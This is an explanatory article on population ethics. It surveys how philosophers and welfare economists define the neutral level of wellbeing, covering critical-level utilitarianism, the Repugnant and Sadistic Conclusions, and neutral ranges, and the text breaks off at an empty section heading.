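# The Neutral Level of Wellbeing: How Philosophers and Welfare Economists Define and Locate It

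## What does it mean for a life to be neutral?

The neutral level of wellbeing is the point on a scale of wellbeing that separates good lives from bad ones. Many writers use the same name for a different threshold, which separates lives whose addition makes the world better from lives whose addition makes it worse. Both thresholds belong to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. They also matter to welfare economists whenever a policy changes both how many people will live and how good their lives will be. Writers disagree about how to define either threshold, whether the two coincide, and whether either is a sharp point.

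A person's *lifetime wellbeing* is how good her whole life is for her. Her *temporal wellbeing* is how well her life is going at a particular time. A *neutral life* is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, and by convention its lifetime wellbeing is zero. This convention doesn't determine which lives are neutral.

### Why the scale needs a zero

Much reasoning about wellbeing does not require a zero. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, gives the example of four lives at 10, 6, 5 and 3 on a scale whose unit and zero are both arbitrary. We can meaningfully say that the gap between the lives at 10 and 6 is twice the gap between the lives at 5 and 3, but not that the life at 10 is twice as good as the life at 5, because another choice of zero would change that ratio.

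Such a scale is good enough for ranking populations of equal size by their totals. Subtracting the same amount c from every life's score lowers the total of a population of n people by n × c, so two populations of the same size keep their order. When the sizes differ, the larger population's total falls by more, which can reverse the order. For example, two people at 10 have a total of 20, and three people at 7 have a total of 21. Subtracting 5 from every score changes the totals to 10 and 6, so the two people now rank higher, though nobody's life has changed. Any c greater than 1 reverses the order in this example. Rankings by average don't change, since 10 is higher than 7 before the subtraction and 5 is higher than 2 after it. Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, notes the same contrast between totals and averages.

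Total utilitarianism, the view that one population is better than another if its sum of lifetime wellbeing is larger, is not fully defined until someone fixes the zero of the wellbeing scale, and not just any zero will do. Brown (2023), in *Better than nothing*, compares the problem with temperature. The Celsius scale has a well-defined zero, the freezing point of water, but the choice is arbitrary and Fahrenheit's is no worse. Brown leaves open whether neutrality is a less arbitrary zero, but he is somewhat optimistic because people already associate a neutral life with "nothing", and nothing with zero.

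### Three comparisons

Calling a life good, or worth living, can involve several different comparisons. Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, separates two of them. The speaker may mean that it is better for the person to go on living than to die now, which compares a longer life with a shorter one. Or she may mean that things are better with this life in the world than they would have been without it, which compares two worlds, one of which lacks the person. A third comparison is between a whole life and some standard life that counts as neutral.

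A life is *worth continuing* if it is better for the person to go on living than to die now. It is *worth living* if it is good for her as a whole, which puts it above zero. It is *worth starting* if adding it makes the world better while leaving other people's wellbeing unchanged. A life can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Broome gives the example of someone who lives happily when young but suffers acutely for some months before she dies. Her life is not worth continuing in those last months, but it may still be well worth living as a whole. Whether it was worth starting is a separate question.

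Extending a life and adding a person have separate neutral levels. *A Life Worth Living* (Broome, 2004), a chapter of *Weighing Lives*, defines the neutral level for extending a life as the level of temporal wellbeing at which living on is exactly as good for the person as dying. *The Neutral Level for Existence* (2004), another chapter of the book, concerns the level of lifetime wellbeing at which adding a person is neither better nor worse than not adding her. Other writers call this level the *critical level*.

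Arrhenius gives the reason for keeping the critical level apart from the zero of personal wellbeing. He distinguishes a life's welfare, which is how good it is for the person living it, from its *contributive value*, which is what it adds to the value of a population. If two populations differ only in that Scott belongs to one of them, the contributive value of his life is the value of the population with him minus its value without him. A total utilitarian thinks this equals Scott's welfare. An average utilitarian, who ranks populations by their average wellbeing, thinks it is positive only if Scott is better off than the average of everyone else, so the same life could improve one population and worsen another. Others, including Broome, as Bykvist (2007) observes, think that Scott's welfare must exceed some positive level before his life adds value.

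These are rival theories about what makes populations good, and the definition of "neutral" should not decide between them. If "neutral" meant "makes no population better or worse", then no life would be neutral on average utilitarianism, and anyone who placed the critical level above zero would be contradicting herself. Arrhenius reasonably thinks that someone who does so is making a substantive claim that might be wrong. "Neutral" should instead be defined by how good the life is for the person living it, and there are four main definitions of this kind.

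### Better than never existing

Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) set the agenda for the field, wrote that a good kind of life is "better than nothing" and a bad kind worse than nothing. Brown finds the phrase puzzling when it applies to a whole life. Someone who has run out of ketchup and puts vinegar on his chips may say that it is better than nothing, meaning that chips with vinegar are better than chips alone. The phrase can be read the same way for the last years of a life, which are added to the years already lived, but when it is applied to a whole life, nothing is left over to serve as the baseline.

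A natural way to define a neutral life is to compare it with never existing. A life is then good if it is better for the person than never having existed, bad if it is worse for her, and neutral if it is equally good. Broome argued in 1993 that this definition fails. If it were better for a woman to live than never to have lived, then never having lived would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for, so living cannot be better for her than never having lived. Parfit had already granted this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and settled for the noncomparative claim that causing someone to exist may be good for her, although it cannot be better for her.

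Rabinowicz replies that the absurd conclusion does not follow. "Better for" is a relation between three things, a person and two states of affairs. States of affairs are abstract and can exist without coming about, so if a woman exists, then her life and her non-existence also exist as states of affairs, and the relation can hold. Her life can therefore be better for her than non-existence. If she had not existed, the relation would not have held, because the person would have been missing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, explain that Broome's argument also needs the principle that whatever is worse for someone would still be worse for her if it came about. They see no reason to accept that principle when the person does not exist in one of the outcomes.

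Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, agree that the comparison makes sense but think this way of rescuing it has an odd result. Suppose a possible person would have an awful life, and his existence depends on a decision not yet taken. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz imagine a guardian angel who acts only for this person's sake and would choose not to create him, so non-existence is better for him. Then the decision is made, irrevocably, not to create him. Because he will now never exist, the relation lacks its third term, and non-existence is no longer better for him. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would rather give up the assumption that nothing can be better or worse for someone who never exists. They find it no more mysterious to say that never being born was worse for a son Nelson never had than to discuss what would have happened if the Pope had married.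 They mean a person as an evaluator describes him across several possible situations. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject the related proposal that a person is an abstract object, since abstract objects have no bodies and cannot be happy or sad.

Logically, Broome's argument does seem to need the extra principle, which he did not defend in the 1993 paper. The definition therefore escapes the charge of absurdity, but it is little help in finding the zero. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's guardian angel prefers that her charge exist if his welfare would be positive and not exist if it would be negative, so we can work out what she would choose only if we already know where positive welfare begins. In *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction* (2015), Arrhenius nonetheless calls the comparison with non-existence the most attractive definition of positive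 welfare for anyone who accepts such comparisons.

Brown has a different objection, which is that the non-existence definition treats whether a life is bad and whether coming into existence harmed the person as the same question. He imagines Annabelle, who has a wretched life and resents her parents for conceiving her when they could have foreseen it. Someone might coherently say that her life is bad but that coming into existence did not harm her, because she had no better life to lose. If comparisons between existence and non-existence are meaningless, as Brown thinks, the definition also implies that no life is good, bad or neutral.

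### More good than bad

On a second definition, a life is good if it contains more good than bad, and neutral if the two cancel out. This definition suits hedonism, the theory that pleasure is the only good thing in a life and pain the only bad one.

Brown shows how judging a life good or bad by whether it contains more pleasure or more pain goes wrong when pain counts for more than pleasure. Suppose that a unit of pain takes away twice what a unit of pleasure adds, so that a life with x units of pleasure and y of pain has the value x − 2y. A life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain then has the value 12 − 16 = −4, and a life with 1 of pleasure and 2 of pain has the value 1 − 4 = −3. The first life counts as good because it contains more pleasure than pain, and the second counts as bad because it contains more pain than pleasure, yet the first is worse.

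A defender will reply that we should instead weigh the goodness of the pleasure against the badness of the pain, and that both lives are bad by this measure. But then she needs to explain when some pleasure is "more good" than some pain is bad. Brown likens this to asking whether a brick is more hard than a pillow is soft. The natural explanation is that the pleasure outweighs the pain when a life containing just those amounts is good overall, but that uses the notion she set out to define. Also, on some theories of wellbeing, there may be no separate goods and bads to add up. For example, a theory might hold that one life is better than another just when it is rational to prefer it, and that this preference depends on how the parts of the whole life fit together.

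### The empty life

It is easier to compare every life with one that contains no goods and no bads. In Brown's example, this empty life has a value of 0, so the lives at −4 and −3 both correctly count as bad, and we don't have to compare unlike things.

Arrhenius considered seven definitions of a neutral life in 2000. He thought the best was that a life is neutral if it has the same welfare as a life without any good or bad components. He defined these components using only comparisons of welfare. A component is good for a person if, other things being equal, their life would have had lower welfare without it, and bad if their life would have had higher welfare without it. Health is a difficult case because a person seems to be either healthy or unhealthy, so every life would have a good or bad component. Arrhenius answers by dividing health into smaller components. A fever is bad for a person,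 for example, but a normal body temperature is neither good nor bad.

In 1997 the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, whom Arrhenius quotes, had put a similar idea in terms of preference. They wrote that a fully informed, selfish and rational person whose life is below neutrality "prefers not to have any of his or her experiences". This wording best fits theories in which only experience can make a life good or bad.

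Broome's 1993 paper contains the standard challenge to the view that an empty life is neutral by definition. If a person is unconscious throughout her life, and so has no pleasures or pains, would it have been better if she had never lived? One might plausibly answer yes. Even someone who answers no has understood an open question, and it would not be open if an empty life were neutral by definition. But the challenge concerns only contributive value, which is whether it is good that the life takes place. Broome makes the same distinction. He suggests that "wellbeing" has a natural zero at the empty life, while the goodness of the life's existing is a separate issue, and he thinks this second issue is the one that matters in ethics.

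Some people will insist that a life in a coma is bad for the person too. Brown's answer is that they must then think it contains something bad, perhaps the absence of pleasure, in which case it is not empty after all. (They will also owe an account of how much pleasure is absent.)

Thomas Nagel raised the opposite doubt. He held that once the good and bad elements of experience are set aside, what remains is itself positive. If so, a life with nothing else in it is already above zero, and a life with somewhat more bad than good could be worth living. In *The Neutrality of Life*, Lee asks how this extra value depends on the length of the life. If it grows in proportion to length, an endless life of grey, neutral experience is better than an excellent life of normal length. If every life instead gets the same fixed bonus, the bonus must outweigh 73 years of net badness to make a mildly bad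 life of that length worth living. But then a one-minute life containing nearly all that badness would also be worth living, though its average quality is some 38 million times worse. Lee argues that every other way of relating the bonus to length leads to one of these two results. The empty-life definition requires his conclusion that life itself adds nothing.

### The shape of a life over time

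The empty life can't define neutrality for a theory of wellbeing that has no list of goods and bads. Broome's own definition in *Weighing Lives* needs no such list, and it compares longer lives with shorter ones rather than existence with non-existence. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the book, Broome sets zero at the level of temporal wellbeing at which it would be neither better nor worse for someone to continue to live. A life spent constantly at that level has zero lifetime wellbeing.

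Brown generalises the idea by asking, for each moment in a life, how good the life would have been had it ended then. The answers can be plotted as a graph. If the line is flat, the length of the life makes no difference to its value, and the life is neutral. A life is good if it is better than a flat one. Another version, which Brown traces to Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, compares a life's final value with its starting value. The starting value is the number, if there is one, that the values of shorter and shorter versions of the life approach as their length approaches zero. The life is good if it finishes higher than it started and bad if it finishes lower.

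The graph tracks accumulated value, so the line for a life of constant pain falls throughout, even if the pain slowly eases. Each further day adds more pain, so the life would have been better had it ended sooner. This is easy to misread because easing pain can make a life seem to be improving. The graph also gives a sensible result for the coma. Anyone who thinks a long coma is worse than a short one should draw a falling line and call the life bad, while anyone who thinks the length makes no difference should draw a flat line and call it neutral.

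Brown then proves that no definition of this kind meets all three of his requirements for every theory of wellbeing. First, there must be exactly one place on the scale for the zero, with good lives above it, bad lives below it and all neutral lives on it. Second, that place must not depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of the original scale. Third, it must depend only on how good lives are and on which lives are shortened versions of which.

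The argument for the first theorem starts with an infinite set of flat lives, one at every whole-number level of wellbeing, positive and negative. Raising every life by one level leaves the set unchanged. Nothing in the set's structure distinguishes one level from another, so the lives must be all good, all bad or all neutral. They cannot all be neutral, because some are better than others. They cannot be all good or all bad either, because the neutral level would then have to lie below or above every life in the set, and the set has no end in either direction.

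One might object that lives could not start at such different heights, because two lives that each last a second could hardly differ much in value. Brown therefore adds a restriction, *convergence*, which requires the values of lives to approach the same number as the lives get shorter. The second theorem shows that this is not quite enough. If lives all start from 0 and climb steadily, each ending twice as high as the one below it (..., ¼, ½, 1, 2, 4, ...), then doubling every value leaves the picture unchanged, so again all the lives must get the same verdict. The natural verdict is that they are all good, but then the zero could be 0, −1 or −50.

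This second failure is much milder, since 0 is the highest of the candidates and Brown allows that picking it might not be arbitrary. The problem disappears if there is also at least one possible flat life, because Broome's definition and the starting-value definition then agree and yield exactly one zero.

How serious these restrictions are depends on which theories of wellbeing they exclude. Convergence rules out average hedonism, which measures a life by its pleasure per unit of time. On that theory, a life of constant high pleasure and a life of constant mild pleasure differ in wellbeing by the same amount however short they are. Excluding average hedonism is no great loss, because it also implies that prolonging a miserable life improves it if the misery to come is a little less intense than the misery so far. Theories that give weight to facts that hold of a life from its first instant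 are harder to dismiss. For example, a woman may prefer not to have been conceived through sexual assault, even if she would never have learned of it. Shortening her life would not weaken that preference. Brown suggests that such facts may not belong to her life in the relevant sense, but he does not claim to have settled the question. Someone who holds a theory of this kind, and who rejects both lists of goods and comparisons with non-existence, has to find another definition, treat neutrality as undefined, or do population ethics without a zero point.

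### Why not ask the person?

Broome's zero depends on whether it is better to go on living. Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) likewise ties the neutral point on a survey scale to the level at which death is neither good nor bad. People's preferences about whether to go on living are imperfect evidence of where that level is. Someone in misery may go on living because she fears the process of dying or will not abandon her family. Arrhenius adds that evolved instincts may lead people to overvalue the prospect of more life.

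A person's own view of their life is worse evidence about a whole life. People care less about past pain, so someone whose early childhood was agony may be glad to continue a life whose total wellbeing is below zero. People also judge their lives by values other than wellbeing. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve describe a man whose life has been mostly struggle and suffering, with few pleasures or achievements, but who still regards it as valuable because he treated others well and bore his troubles with fortitude. A villain who repents at the end of a comfortable life may not regard his life as valuable. Both men may be right, but they are not reporting their lifetime wellbeing.

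## How good must a life be for adding it to make the world better?

Total utilitarians think that adding a life makes the world better if the life is good for the person who lives it and makes no one else worse off. They therefore put the critical level at zero. This view implies what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. In Parfit's statement of it, which Arrhenius (2013) quotes in *Repugnant Conclusion*, any population, however large and happy, is worse than some much larger one in which every life is only just worth living.

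Ten people at wellbeing level 50 have a total of 500, and 1,000 people at level 1 have a total of 1,000, so the 1,000 are the better population. More generally, any population of more than n × h/e people at a low positive level e has a higher total than n people at a high level h, however close e is to zero.

People who never add up wellbeing can still reach the same conclusion. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) prove this in general in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, and their proof also works with the figures above. Suppose we start with ten people at 50 and add 990 people at 0.5, leaving the ten as they were. This is an improvement according to *Pareto plus*, the principle that adding a good life always improves the world. Sharing the new total of 995 equally gives each of the 1,000 people 0.995, which is at least as good unless we favour inequality for its own sake. Raising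 everyone to 1 is then a further improvement. Since each step was an improvement or at least no loss, 1,000 people at 1 are better than ten at 50.

Blackorby and his co-authors reject Pareto plus because it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, which they find unacceptable. They also object that it seems to imply that people who don't exist have interests. This second objection is weak, because they themselves think that adding a sufficiently good life improves the world, although nobody would have missed out had it not been added. If a life at 50 can improve the world in this way, a life at 1 might too. The case against Pareto plus therefore rests on the first objection.

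### Raising the critical level

In 1984 Blackorby and Donaldson proposed *critical-level utilitarianism*, which gives a population the value

(u₁ − α) + (u₂ − α) + … + (uₙ − α),

where uᵢ is the lifetime wellbeing of person i and α is the critical level. This is the same as the number of people times the amount by which their average wellbeing exceeds α. If α is zero, we are back with total utilitarianism. If α is 5, a life at 1 is still good for the person who lives it, but adding it subtracts 4 from the value of the world.

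| Population | Value when α = 0 | Value when α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 50 | 500 | 450 |
| 1,000 people at 1 | 1,000 | −4,000 |
| 1,000 people at 6 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Ten people at −20 | −200 | −250 |

With α at 5, the ten people at 50 are better than the 1,000 at 1, or any larger number at 1. But 1,000 people at 6 are better than the ten, so the same kind of trade-off occurs just above the critical level. Bykvist (2007), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral*, points out that how much this matters depends on what a life at the critical level is like. If it is mediocre, the result is still disturbing. If it is fairly good, many people will accept that a huge population of such lives could be better than a small population of superb ones.

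A positive level does not imply that people between zero and α would be better dead, because, as Blackorby and colleagues explain, ending a life early leaves the number of people who ever live unchanged. Suppose α is 5, one person is at 50 and another is at 1, which gives a value of 45 − 4 = 41. Adding the second person lowered the value from 45 to 41, and if killing her would reduce her lifetime wellbeing to 0, it would lower the value further, to 45 − 5 = 40.

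### The price of a positive level

The problem is in the last row of the table, where ten people at −20 have a value of −250 and 1,000 people at 1 have a value of −4,000. A population of bad lives therefore ranks above a population of good ones. Arrhenius (2000) calls this the Sadistic Conclusion in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*. He states it for additions to an existing population, where it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good lives, even though neither addition affects anyone else.

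Critical-level utilitarianism also implies a stronger version, on which every population of bad lives, however terrible, is better than some population of good lives. With α at 5, a million people at −1,000 have a value of −1,005 million, and 252 million people at 1 have a value of −1,008 million. Raising α makes the trade just above it easier to accept but makes this problem worse. If 5 is the level of a fairly good life, adding enough people whose lives are almost that good is worse than adding a few miserable people. Each person at 4.9 subtracts only 0.1, but 2,501 of them subtract 250.1, while the ten people at −20 subtract 250.

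Arrhenius found another odd result for lives below the critical level. If that level is 5, a hundred people at wellbeing 1 have a value of −400, and 1,000 people at 3 have a value of −2,000. The second population ranks lower even though it is larger and perfectly equal, every life in it is better, and its average and total wellbeing are higher.

### Why Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson accept the price

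Their main reason is *existence independence*, the requirement that a comparison of two outcomes should not depend on the existence or wellbeing of people who are equally well off in both. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2001) illustrates it with a single parent who has a disabled child and can either spend resources on that child or have a second child and spend them on the second. In the first case, the parent would have a wellbeing level of 6 and the child 5. In the second, the parent would have 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. Euclid is long dead, so his wellbeing is the same in both cases, and existence independence requires that the comparison not depend on how well off he was or whether he existed.

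An average utilitarian has to find out how well Euclid's life went. If his wellbeing was 4, the average is 5 with one child and 4 with two, so one child is better. If it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so two children are better. Total utilitarians can ignore Euclid, but they favour two children because the family's total wellbeing is then 12 instead of 11, and many people think this conclusion is wrong. Critical-level utilitarians can ignore him too, and they favour one child whenever α is above 1. If α is 5, the family's value is 1 with one child and −3 with two.

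Existence independence also explains why the critical level has to be the same everywhere. Suppose that adding someone at level 5 to one population leaves its value unchanged. The people already there are equally well off before and after, so the comparison can't depend on who they are or how many there are, and 5 must be the critical level for every other population too. If the level could vary with population size, the better choice could again depend on facts about Euclid. Blackorby and colleagues consider a critical level of 0 for populations of up to three and 9 for larger ones. The second child is then the better choice if Euclid had no siblings, and the worse choice if he had an identical twin.

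Blackorby and colleagues report a proof that only critical-level utilitarianism and its variants, which give extra weight to people who are badly off, satisfy existence independence together with four other requirements. In a population of fixed size, it should be an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses, and it shouldn't matter who has which life. Small changes in wellbeing should not cause abrupt changes in the ranking, and at least one population must have a critical level. These requirements support a fixed critical level, α, but don't determine whether it is above zero. If we also want to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, α must be positive. If we instead insist that adding a good life is always better and adding a bad life always worse, α must be zero.

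Almost everyone in the debate agrees that α should not be negative, because adding some bad lives would then make the world better. Average utilitarianism has this defect. Two people at 6 and −14 have an average of −4, so adding someone at −2 raises the average.

Blackorby and colleagues prove that no principle can satisfy both their basic axioms and *utility independence*, have only non-negative critical levels, and avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion. Utility independence is weaker than existence independence because it allows the ranking to depend on how many unaffected people there are, though not on how well off they are. The table shows why the result holds for a single critical level α, since setting α at zero implies the Repugnant Conclusion and setting it any higher implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

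They choose the Sadistic Conclusion and give two reasons for not minding it much. The first is that it only adds up judgements they already accept. If adding a life at 1 makes things worse, adding enough such lives must eventually make things worse than a given population of bad lives. The second is that we may never have to act on it. If an outcome with an average above α is available, it has a positive value and is therefore better than any population of bad lives or of good lives below α.

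The second reason holds if the Sadistic Conclusion is about whole populations, as they define it, but not if it is about additions to an existing population, as in Arrhenius's version. Suppose 1,000 people already exist at wellbeing level 50, which gives a value of 45,000 when α is 5. Adding ten people at −20 lowers the value to 44,750, and adding 1,000 people at 1 lowers it to 41,000. If these are the only options, the critical-level utilitarian must prefer to add the ten miserable people, even though average wellbeing stays far above 5 in both cases.

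Blackorby and colleagues also construct a restricted version of their theory that avoids both conclusions as they define them. It uses the critical-level formula when average wellbeing is above α, average wellbeing when that average is between zero and α, and total wellbeing when the average is zero or below. Under this version, however, the parent's decision again depends on Euclid. It also gives the same result for the ten miserable people, because it keeps the original formula for well-off populations.

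### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

Someone might decide that Euclid matters after all, give up independence, and hope to escape both conclusions that way. Arrhenius shows that this is not enough. His theorem assumes neither independence nor the existence of a critical level. It shows that no ranking based only on wellbeing can avoid the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions while meeting four other conditions:

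- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the first is better.
- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
- There is some number of excellent lives such that adding them along with one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding the same number of people, all with barely good lives.
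- A perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average wellbeing.

The proof arranges four populations in a circle. In W, everyone has the same barely good life. X consists of many excellent lives and one slightly bad life. Y has fewer excellent lives and some barely good ones. Z has the same excellent lives as Y and more barely good lives, which are worse than those in Y but better than those in W. W and Z are the same size.

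1. W is at least as good as X. To avoid the Sadistic Conclusion, replacing the bad life in X with many barely good ones must not make things worse. Moving from that unequal population to W, which is equal and has a higher average, must not make things worse either.
2. X is at least as good as Y, by the condition that lets excellent lives make up for one slightly bad life.
3. Y is at least as good as Z. If the Repugnant Conclusion is false, we can choose excellent lives that no number of barely good lives can beat. These lives alone are at least as good as a large equal population at a barely good level, which is at least as good as the unequal Z. If the barely good lives in Y do no harm, Y is at least as good as the excellent lives alone, and so as Z. If they do harm, the more numerous and worse lives in Z do at least as much.
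4. Z is better than W, because they are the same size and everyone in Z is better off.

W would therefore have to be better than itself. The proof assumes that we can rank any two populations, and people who replace the critical level with a range give up that assumption.

The theorem weakens the Sadistic Conclusion as an objection to critical-level utilitarianism in particular, because every theory that ranks all populations by wellbeing has some unattractive implication. Yew-Kwang Ng's theory, for example, multiplies average wellbeing by a number that grows ever more slowly with population size. Arrhenius applies one version of it to a population of one person with a wellbeing of 100. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so Ng's theory can also rank adding a bad life above adding good ones.

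### Broome's arguments and Bykvist's replies

Broome has two arguments for a positive level that don't rely on the Repugnant Conclusion. He thinks the level is vague, but the arguments are easier to follow if we treat it as a sharp level v. On his definition, a life at zero is spent entirely at the level where living on is no better than dying, which he describes as "perhaps as bad as life in a coma". He finds it very plausible that it would be better if such a life never started, which would put v above zero.

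Bykvist asks what is bad about this life. It can't be bad for the person, because then dying would be better for her than living on, and her wellbeing would be below zero. Broome elsewhere suggests that life in a coma is bad because it is meaningless. But in his theory, the value of an outcome depends only on people's wellbeing and its distribution, and Bykvist argues that neither reflects meaninglessness. A life that scores 0 at every moment might be spent in a coma, or it might be spent in worthwhile activity, where the displeasure of struggle exactly balances the pleasure of anticipation, and fatigue balances the pleasure of success.

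Broome could answer that he needs no explanation in terms of meaning, since his formula gives any life at zero the value −v. That is consistent, but it weakens his argument, which is persuasive because it uses the coma as its example. A coma is only one way of living at zero. The formula must give the busy, balanced life the same value, and it is much less obvious that the busy life would have been better not started.

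Broome's other argument concerns the value of longevity. In one outcome, one person lives for four periods at a temporal wellbeing of 1. In the other, two people each live for two periods at 1. Broome adds up wellbeing over time, so the long life is worth 4 − v, and the short lives are worth 2 − v each, or 4 − 2v together. The long life is better if v is positive, and the outcomes are equally good if v is zero. A positive v therefore seems to explain why most people think a couple should save their child's life rather than let the child die and have another, even if the wellbeing at each time would be the same.

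Bykvist doubts that longevity explains the conviction. If the couple let their child die, she is worse off than she would have been, whereas not conceiving a second child makes nobody worse off. Broome's formula doesn't reflect this difference, because it ranks the outcomes the same way even when the choice comes before any of the people exist and different people would live in each outcome, so that nobody is made worse off. Parents also have special duties to the children they already have, which suggests that the conviction is about what the couple ought to do rather than which outcome is better.

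A positive level also gives the expected answer only if it is very high. Suppose death would deprive the existing child of 40 units of lifetime wellbeing, and a new child would have a life at 100. Creating the new child adds 100 − v, so saving the existing child is better only if v is above 60. Most people would save the child without asking how happy the replacement would be. For saving the child to be better in every case, v would have to be close to the level of a blissful life. But with v that high, it could be better to create some miserable people than a huge number of nearly blissful ones. I see no way for Broome to keep this argument with a moderate v.

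 A moderate v captures the conviction only when the two children would fare about equally well.

### The case for zero

Bykvist concludes that Broome should set the level at zero and accept the Repugnant Conclusion. A utilitarian cares about what is good and bad for people, so whether a new life would be good for the person who lives it should matter a great deal to whether creating her makes the world better. Broome also gives up the most obvious reason for a higher level, which is to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. He thinks we have reason to find it repugnant only if we accept the intuition that adding people is usually neutral, which he rejects as a claim about goodness. He also distrusts intuitions about very large numbers.

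Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, defend accepting the Repugnant Conclusion on the ground that no plausible theory avoids it. Their argument relies on people who exist whatever we choose. If 10,000 people already live at a wellbeing of −20, adding 1,000 people at 1 raises the average to about −18.1, while adding ten people at 50 raises it only to about −19.9. Average utilitarianism seemed to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but here it favors adding the 1,000 barely good lives. Budolfson and Spears extend the claim to critical-level utilitarianism, but as worded, the claim seems to hold there only for added lives above the critical level, α. If α is 5, adding the 1,000 people subtracts 4,000 from total value and adding the ten contributes 450, so the theory favors the ten whoever else exists.

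In *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics*, Vallentyne criticizes a positive critical level but doesn't want it lowered to zero. He holds that an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone. If we ought always to do what is best, a critical level of 2 makes it wrong to create a person with a wellbeing of 1, even when this is the best life she could have and nobody else is affected. Vallentyne thinks creating her wrongs no one. He objects equally to the implication that it can be wrong not to create a happy person, which also follows from a level of zero. Broome can resist both objections because his claims are about which outcomes are better, and he doesn't hold that we must always bring about the best one.

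Distrust of our intuitions about large numbers supports Bykvist more than it supports defenders of a positive level. The Repugnant Conclusion is most troubling when it compares billions of excellent lives with an unimaginable number of poor ones, but the Sadistic Conclusion can arise with only three people. With α at 5, adding one person at −1 has a value of −6 and adding two people at 1 has a value of −8, so adding the single bad life is better. Lowering α to 0.5 barely helps, since adding one person at −1 (a value of −1.5) is still better than adding four people at 0.1 (−1.6). Someone already convinced that adding a barely good life makes the world worse can accept these results, but the main reason for believing that was to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

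## Is the threshold for adding people a point, a range or a vague boundary?

Critical-level utilitarianism puts the threshold at a single point, but many people doubt that the threshold is so precise. They think it is bad to create someone who will suffer terribly, and perhaps good to create someone whose life will be wonderful. For a wide range of lives in between, they think adding a person is neither good nor bad. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the *intuition of neutrality*. He quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

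The intuition shapes practical judgements. When a government makes roads safer, the people it saves have descendants who would not otherwise have existed. These descendants will usually have far more total wellbeing than the people saved, yet economists leave them out when they value road safety. Broome thinks this is because we don't count the goodness of a new life at all. Another explanation is that extra people use up scarce resources, but existing people use resources too, and we work hard to keep them alive.

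### Why the additions can't all be equally good

If "neutral" means that adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before, at most one level of wellbeing can be neutral. Suppose Adam is at level 3 and Eve is at 4, and adding Cain would be neutral at both level 1 and level 3. Then the world with Cain at 1 and the world with Cain at 3 are both exactly as good as the world without him, and therefore as good as each other. But the world with Cain at 3 is better, because he is better off and nobody is worse off.

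Anyone who wants more than one neutral level has to say that the worlds with and without Cain are *incommensurate*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother and leaving to join the Free French Forces. Neither choice seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly safer route to Britain would make leaving the better choice, but it would not settle the matter. Two worlds can both be incommensurate with a third even though one of them is better than the other, so the contradiction about Cain disappears. The result is a *neutral range*, an interval of levels at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse.

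### Greedy neutrality

Broome's main objection to such a range uses a version of Parfit's mere addition paradox, which Rabinowicz sets out with four worlds. Levels 1 and 3 are both in the neutral range.

| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | does not exist |

B differs from A only in adding Cain at a neutral level, so A is not better than B. C is better than B, because Cain gains 2 units, Eve loses only 1, and the result is more equal. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, so C is not worse than A. But moving from A to C takes one unit from Eve and adds Cain at a neutral level, and a bad change and a neutral change should together make things worse.

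C isn't better than A either. A is better than D, since Eve is better off in A, so if C were better than A, it would also be better than D. But C differs from D only by the addition of Cain, which is neutral, so C isn't better than D. A and C are therefore incommensurate, and adding Cain has cancelled out Eve's loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality *greedy* because it cancels out bad changes and, in other examples, good ones.

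Broome thinks this is a serious problem in practice. Global warming will kill a great many people, and it will also change how many people ever live. We feel able to call it terrible without estimating the change in population because we assume that change is neutral. But if neutrality is greedy, the change in population may cancel the badness of the deaths. Changes in population tend to persist through later generations and become very large, so Broome concludes that we would have to regard global warming as probably neither good nor bad. The same would be true of tax reforms and most other policies. He finds this absurd and gives up the intuition that adding people is neutral as a claim about goodness, though he allows that it may still hold as a claim about duty. For example, a couple may do nothing wrong by not having a child, even if having one would improve the world.

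Could there be a neutral range that isn't greedy? An example in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews shows that there could not, at least if "better than" is transitive. Let the range run from 0 to 10, and consider three worlds with two people each:

- In F, Ann is at 10 and Ben is at 1.
- In G, Ann is at 1 and Cleo is at 10.
- In H, Cleo is at 1 and Ben is at 10.

Ann is the only person in both F and G, and she is worse off in G. The move from F to G otherwise only removes one neutral life and adds another, so if neutral changes never cancel bad ones, G is worse than F. By the same reasoning, H is worse than G because of Cleo, and F is worse than H because of Ben, which would make F worse than itself.

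### Rabinowicz's defence of the range

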